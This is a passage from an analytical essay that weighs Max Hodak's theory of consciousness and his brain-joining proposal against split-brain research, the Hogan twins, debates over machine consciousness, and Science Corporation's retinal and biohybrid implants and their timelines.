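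Hodak's larger problem is that he has no equation. One of the simplest that physicists write for a field with a source, in units that set the speed of light and Planck's reduced constant to 1, is

∂²φ/∂t² − ∇²φ + m²φ = gJ

Here φ is the value of the field, m determines its range, J is whatever produces it, and g is the coupling strength, which sets how much field a given source produces. Hodak would need to supply all of these, or their equivalents in a more complicated theory, along with a measurable effect. J is the hardest to specify. If it is an ordinary local quantity, such as electric charge, then ordinary objects such as rocks and kettles produce qualia too. If it is activity under feedback control, then it depends on how an extended circuit would respond to a disturbance, which a local field cannot respond to.

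If the field affects matter, physicists can study it like any other force, and Carroll's limits apply. *Consciousness as a State of Matter* (2014) makes the same point about studying souls. If the field doesn't affect matter, it has no influence on what people say about their experience. People who joined their brains might feel something new, but they would give the same description of it if the field didn't exist.

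Electromagnetic field theories of consciousness avoid this problem because they use a field that already has equations and known effects on matter. *An Integration of Integrated Information Theory with Fundamental Physics* (2014) argues that no other known field is a serious candidate. The strong and weak forces barely reach beyond an atomic nucleus, and gravity only attracts, so it cannot build complex structures by itself. The electromagnetic field has a long range and both attracts and repels. Some evidence also suggests that the brain's own field could influence its activity. Flavio Fröhlich and David McCormick reported in 2010 that electric fields about as strong as those the brain produces altered the rhythm of activity in slices of ferret visual cortex.

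These theories still have to explain why a pattern in the field feels like something, which is no easier than explaining it for a pattern of spikes. They also have to explain what sets a boundary, because the field extends through the skull to the scalp, where electrodes can detect it. But an experimenter can alter the field and see what happens, which nobody can do with a field of qualia.

### What a machine would need

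If functionalism is true, a machine with the right organisation would be conscious whatever it was made of. On an electromagnetic theory, a chip could perform the same computation as a brain and have no experience, because its field would have a different pattern. If consciousness depended on a new physical field, engineers would be worse off, since they would not know which hardware could excite it.

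Hodak evidently thinks intelligence, at least, is substrate-independent. He told Y Combinator that the brain is a computer, "almost literally", and that people who dismiss language models as glorified autocomplete don't know what they are talking about. But he separates intelligence from consciousness. He thinks AI research ends in superintelligent machines and BCI research in conscious ones, once people understand what the brain is taking advantage of. He also says there may be no way to measure whether something is conscious. If so, a language model's fluent conversation cannot establish what, if anything, it experiences.

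In *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (*Nature*, 2026), Seth, Block and Tononi also separate intelligence from consciousness, but they are much more pessimistic about machines. They conclude that silicon-based AI is "unlikely to be or become conscious" however intelligent it is, and that researchers should assume by default that it is not. They also challenge the assumption that the right computation is enough for consciousness, and they appeal to theories in which consciousness depends on what a system is made of.

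Their views are closer to Hodak's than this suggests. Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, but that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as AI becomes more brain-like or life-like. Hodak's planned implant contains living neurons, so Seth would find it harder to rule out consciousness in a machine that people joined through such implants than in a data centre.

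Mitchell agrees that current AI systems are probably not conscious but thinks the *Nature* article claims too much about future ones. The article lists several things that might make biology special, including electromagnetic fields, metabolism and the way living things maintain themselves. Mitchell finds little evidence or argument that any of these matters. The distinction between intelligence and consciousness does not supply that argument, because it shows only that an intelligent machine need not be conscious.

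In *Unconscious by default?*, the neuroscientist Steve Fleming (2026) objects to how the authors draw that distinction. They define intelligence so broadly, as "doing, or performing functions", that any ability a scientist could measure in a machine counts as intelligence, so no experiment could count in favour of machine consciousness. Yet the study of human consciousness has progressed by comparing conscious with unconscious processing and finding functions that go with conscious processing, such as making information widely available in the brain and monitoring one's own thoughts. Fleming thinks it is an open empirical question whether such functions need biological detail. Even if they do, he thinks engineers might one day reproduce that detail in silicon.

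Fleming is right about the definition, although the hard problem could remain unsolved even if a machine performed all these functions. He also compares consciousness to life. In the nineteenth century many people thought that living things needed a vital spark, but biologists later explained life without one. A field of qualia could turn out to be a similar mistake. Hodak can agree with Fleming that experiments should decide whether a machine is conscious, but Fleming relies on tests of what a system can do, while Hodak wants people to connect themselves to it.

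## Testing the theory by joining brains

Hodak thinks intelligence and consciousness can exist separately, so he does not expect a machine's behaviour to settle whether it feels anything. A person can directly check only their own experience. So to prove a theory of consciousness, he says in *After Neuralink, Max Hodak is building something even wilder*, "you have to see it for yourself."

This would make BCIs research instruments. A theory such as feedback control would specify which signals bring new activity into an experience. Engineers would build a device that supplies those signals, and a volunteer would connect to it to find out whether their experience had grown.

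Hodak has other motives for building BCIs. Arena Magazine traces his interest to *The Matrix*, which he saw in fifth grade. The film led him to think that only the brain really matters if technology can act on it directly. He also calls BCIs a "longevity-adjacent" story, because people might one day move their consciousness out of a failing body instead of curing every disease in it. Anyone considering this would first want to know whether the new hardware could have experiences.

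### The cable argument

Hodak's case that a device could join two brains has four steps:

1. The two hemispheres of a normal brain share one experience.
2. The signals that bind them cross a cable: the corpus callosum, which has about 200 million nerve fibres, or a deeper route through the thalamus.
3. These signals are electrical pulses. If a surgeon cut the cable, a radio that delivered the same pulses at the same times would restore the single experience.
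4. So a similar link between two people's brains could give them one experience.

Hodak concludes that engineers could redraw the border of a brain to take in four hemispheres, a device or a whole group of people.

Step 4 needs more than the first three steps provide. Unlike the brains of two adult strangers, the two hemispheres of one brain grew up together, learned to use each other's signals and share a brainstem. Even if the strangers' brains contain similar representations, as Hodak expects, something has to translate between them, because similar representations can be encoded differently. Learning might provide some of this translation. Hodak told Y Combinator that a person who sees a light flash in proportion to a neuron's firing can learn to control almost any neuron in the cortex within minutes. It is unknown whether anyone could learn to use millions of signals from another brain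 at once.

### What happens when surgeons cut the cable

Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum to stop severe epilepsy from spreading, which provides a test of step 2. In experiments by Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues, patients looked at the centre of a screen while a picture or word appeared briefly on one side. The left hemisphere, which usually controls speech, receives the right side of the view. Patients could name things on the right but said they had seen nothing on the left, even though their left hand could pick out the correct object. In *Split-Brain* (2020), De Haan, Corballis and colleagues describe a patient known as Joe who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand in response to the word "Texas" but could not explain why.

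These results suggest two experiences in one head, but later results are less clear. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that two patients responded far better than chance with the left hand, the right hand or the voice, whichever side the picture was on. The patients still could not compare pictures on opposite sides. Pinto's group concluded that a split-brain patient has one mind that receives unintegrated visual information. Lukas Volz and Gazzaniga suspect that the hemispheres signal to each other through tiny movements of the eyes or face. Pinto's group replies that such cues carry about one bit, too little for most of the tasks.

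De Haan and colleagues, who include both Pinto and Volz, conclude that the evidence cannot yet show whether these patients have one experience or two. If they have two, the callosum probably carries the binding signals. If they have one, the deeper connections that surgeons leave intact may be enough for binding, a possibility Hodak allows for when he mentions the thalamus. This flexibility makes step 2 hard to refute, because no operation on a living person cuts every connection between the hemispheres. *Hemispheric disparity theory* would instead undermine step 1, because it holds that the unity of the mind is only apparent and that the callosum is not essential to it.

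In 2025 Tyler Santander, Michael Miller and colleagues reported that completely cutting the corpus callosum severely disrupted coordinated activity between the brain's hemispheres, but that sparing about a centimetre of fibres at the back was enough to preserve it. The study measured brain activity, not the number of experiences, but it suggests that a useful artificial link might need far fewer than 200 million fibres.

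### Whether a radio would do

Functionalists should accept step 3 if the radio plays the same causal role as the cable. In other theories, the physical link matters more. Some electromagnetic theories hold that an experience ends at a physical boundary in the field, which a comment on *Abandoning functionalism some intuition pumps* presents as an elegant solution to the binding problem. If so, a radio could carry every pulse without removing the boundary. The wiring also matters in integrated information theory, so a link that routed everything through a few chips might fail to join the hemispheres.

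A thought experiment in Gidon, Aru and Larkum's *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (2022) makes the difficulty sharper for Hodak. They imagine recording the impulses of all the neurons in someone's brain during an experience and playing them back into the same neurons. In the case of the cable, suppose the radio stops relaying live pulses and plays a recording that happens to match them exactly. Every neuron fires as before, but the hemispheres no longer influence each other.

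Hodak's account implies that this breaks the unity, because neither hemisphere can now correct the other's activity. He tells Arena Magazine that the cable is "just electrical pulses", but his theory also requires those pulses to depend on what each hemisphere is doing. Yet the neurons that control speech fire as before, so the person would say exactly the same things in both cases and no report could reveal the difference.

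### The Hogan twins

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins born in Canada in 2006 who share a skull, are the nearest thing to a natural test of step 4. Each twin's hemispheres are connected normally, and brain scans show a bridge of tissue from one twin's thalamus to the other's. The published evidence on what crosses the bridge comes mostly from their family, their doctors and journalists. In a 2011 article for *The New York Times Magazine*, Susan Dominus described how Tatiana, who disliked ketchup, tried to scrape it off her own tongue while Krista was eating it. Hodak says that the twins can see through each other's eyes to some degree and coordinate without speaking, and that each can tell her sister's thoughts from her own.

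If these reports are right, information about taste and sight can pass between two brains through living tissue. Hodak wants to know how the receiving twin experiences this information. He says most people have two "image modes", what they see with their eyes open and what they imagine, and asks whether the twins have three or four. If Krista had only two, what Tatiana sees might blend into her own view or seem like something she imagined. A third mode could be a separate field showing what Tatiana sees, and a fourth could show what Tatiana imagines.

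Even four modes would not prove that the twins share an experience. Krista's brain might use signals from the bridge to produce its own experience of the scene while Tatiana's brain produces another, as when two people watch the same film. Arena Magazine describes the case this way, with one stimulus creating two "copies" of an experience. Hodak needs the stronger possibility, in which a single experience belongs to both twins. The ketchup story is compatible with either, because the twins could have had two separate tastes or reacted differently to the same one.

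Nobody seems to have published a controlled study of the question. A useful experiment would be to show each twin a separate shape and ask whether the two shapes match, a comparison that split-brain patients usually fail. Success would show that detailed visual information from both twins comes together somewhere in the joined brains, but not whether the twins share an experience of it.

### When two people share only part of an experience

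The twins might also have what philosophers call partial unity, in which their experiences are neither fully joined nor fully separate. Suppose they do share a single taste, T. Krista would experience T together with what she sees, A, and Tatiana would experience T together with what she sees, B, but nobody would experience A and B together.

The relation "experienced together with" would not be transitive, because A would be experienced together with T, and T with B, but not A with B. If the relation were always transitive, experiences would fall into separate groups with no members in common, as Hodak's boundary question assumes. Under partial unity, the groups overlap, and there may be no simple answer to how many experiences there are. Feedback control permits this overlap, since controllers in both brains could hold the same thalamic activity in place. De Haan and colleagues likewise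 suggest that the answer for split-brain patients may lie between one and two.

Some philosophers reject partial unity because nobody can imagine what it would be like. I don't find this very persuasive, since Krista's experience of T and A might seem complete to her. But if nothing seems missing or different, she cannot tell by introspection whether the taste is shared or her own copy, which is a problem for a first-person test.

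### What a joined person's report would prove

A volunteer who said "we became one" would be some evidence, but the same words could come from a brain that had only received a flood of unfamiliar signals. People can also be wrong about how well their own brains have combined information. *Visual integration across fixation* (Pinto, Villa and colleagues, 2023) reports 144 trials with a split-brain patient, DDC. He saw two shapes for 0.12 seconds, said whether they matched and rated his confidence. When both shapes were on the same side, he did better than chance and was highly confident 21% of the time. When they were on opposite sides, he was only guessing, yet he was highly confident 52% of the time.

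Pinto and colleagues think that DDC's conscious mind remains unified but an automatic process that joins the two sides has failed. In a second experiment, DDC could combine a shape on one side with a later instruction on the other. If they are right, his sense of unity was accurate and only his judgement about the shapes was wrong. But his experience of a seamless view did not guarantee that the shapes in it had been compared.

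A better test of Hodak's theory would compare two links between brains that carry the same information, only one of which meets the theory's condition for binding. The experimenters would switch between the links without telling the volunteers. If the volunteers repeatedly reported a change at the point Hodak's theory predicted, and rival theories predicted no change, the reports would be impressive evidence for his theory. They could still result from a change in what each brain does separately.

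Machines add another problem, because a person can hear through a cochlear implant without anyone concluding that the implant hears. The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe proposed a test meant to address this. An artificial hemisphere would replace one of a person's own, process half of the visual field and connect to the remaining hemisphere roughly as the callosum does. If the person then experienced both halves of the scene, Watanabe would infer that the machine supports visual experience, on the grounds that the natural hemisphere does not receive enough detail to produce the other half by itself.

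Watanabe's motives resemble Hodak's. In his talk abstract in OIST's *Career Exploration*, he suggests overcoming the hard problem with new laws of nature and testing those laws by trying to build artificial consciousness. He argues that doing this without a subjective test would be like developing aircraft by trial and error in space. Kanai has also proposed connecting a brain to a machine to test whether the machine is conscious. Interalia Magazine's *Creating Artificial Consciousness* describes his wider aim of understanding consciousness by creating it.

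Watanabe's test is more informative than simply plugging a brain into a machine, because it limits what the human side can do alone. That limit is hard to set because too narrow a link might not bind the machine to the brain, while too wide a link might let the natural hemisphere construct the whole scene from the machine's signals. The volunteer would also have to describe fine detail in the new half, since DDC's case shows that a feeling of completeness is not enough.

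### What PRIMA and the mice have shown

PRIMA, Science Corporation's retinal implant, is the company's most advanced product. A camera on a pair of glasses captures the scene, and a projector sends it in infrared light to a two-millimetre-wide chip under the retina. The chip's roughly 400 electrodes stimulate the bipolar cells, which normally receive signals from the rods and cones. In the main trial, 38 people received the implant. Frank Holz and colleagues reported in 2025 that 26 of the 32 people assessed after a year had a clinically meaningful improvement in vision. *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale* (Landymore, 2026) reported European approval in July. Science Corporation's *Biohybrid* lists an October announcement that the benefit had lasted 36 months.

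Hodak describes the resulting experience as normal sight, but in black and white and with a small field of view. He contrasts this with what patients saw using an earlier implant from Second Sight. That implant stimulated the cells that form the optic nerve, which receive the image after the retina has compressed it, so patients saw scattered flashes and had to work out which letter they made. PRIMA supplies the image before this compression, and patients see a shape.

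This is good evidence about where to send a signal so that a person perceives shapes, but it does not test phenomenal unity. The Second Sight patients could not see the flashes as a letter, but presumably they experienced all the flashes together, along with the sounds in the room. PRIMA would have improved what they saw without changing how many experiences there were. Its signals also enter through the eye, so a brain that was already unified does any binding.

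The biohybrid interface is more relevant to joining brains. Hodak rejects ordinary electrodes for this purpose because they damage tissue. Science Corporation's *Biohybrid neural interfaces* gives the example of destroying 10,000 cells to record from 1,000. That may be worthwhile for a badly injured patient, but it would be disastrous with millions of channels. The biohybrid device rests on the brain's surface and holds engineered neurons in tiny wells. The cell bodies stay there while the fibres grow into the brain. Light activates these neurons, and electrodes record from them.

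In the company's mouse experiment, five of nine animals learned to move left or right when the device was active, so the grafted neurons could influence the brain in at least some animals. But choosing between left and right requires only one bit of information, and a mouse could learn the same task from a tap on the paw.

The first sensor tested in humans will contain no neurons. It will have 520 recording electrodes in an area the size of a pea, according to *Max Hodak's Science Corp. is preparing to place its first sensor*. Murat Günel, a Yale neurosurgeon, plans to place it on the brains of patients who already need major surgery. He said in April 2026 that starting trials in 2027 would be "optimistic". The trials had not begun by November, according to Technopolis News' *Science Corporation valued at $3.5B after $400M round* (2026).

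PRIMA has about one electrode for every 500,000 fibres in the corpus callosum. Science Corporation plans biohybrid devices with hundreds of thousands of neurons and considers a million practical, or one for every 200 fibres. These ratios are only a rough guide, because one grafted neuron can form many connections and nobody knows how many connections binding needs. Speech does not merge two minds, yet Hodak estimates that it carries about 40 bits a second, compared with about 10 for implants that let paralysed people control a cursor.

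### Hodak's forecasts for 2035

Hodak predicts that biohybrid interfaces will be available to patients in need by 2035 and "really ubiquitous" by the late 2040s. He also predicts that around 2035 the first patient will be able to choose between dying of pancreatic cancer and being "inserted into the matrix". He was vaguer in March 2026, when he told Y Combinator that 2035 was an "event horizon" past which he could not see.

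In December 2025, Hodak expected PRIMA to launch the following summer, and it received European approval in July. That record is encouraging, but PRIMA was already near the end of a long process. The first people to receive an early version got it around the end of 2017, more than eight years before approval. If the first person received a biohybrid device with living neurons in 2028 and approval took as long, it would come in about 2036. AI could speed up the design work, but surgeons would still have to wait to see whether the grafts remained safe and useful.

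So 2035 is a little early but possible for a medical device. The forecast about the cancer patient is much less plausible, because it requires both a way to preserve a whole person in a machine and a good reason to believe the person would still feel anything there. A working biohybrid interface would not by itself provide either.
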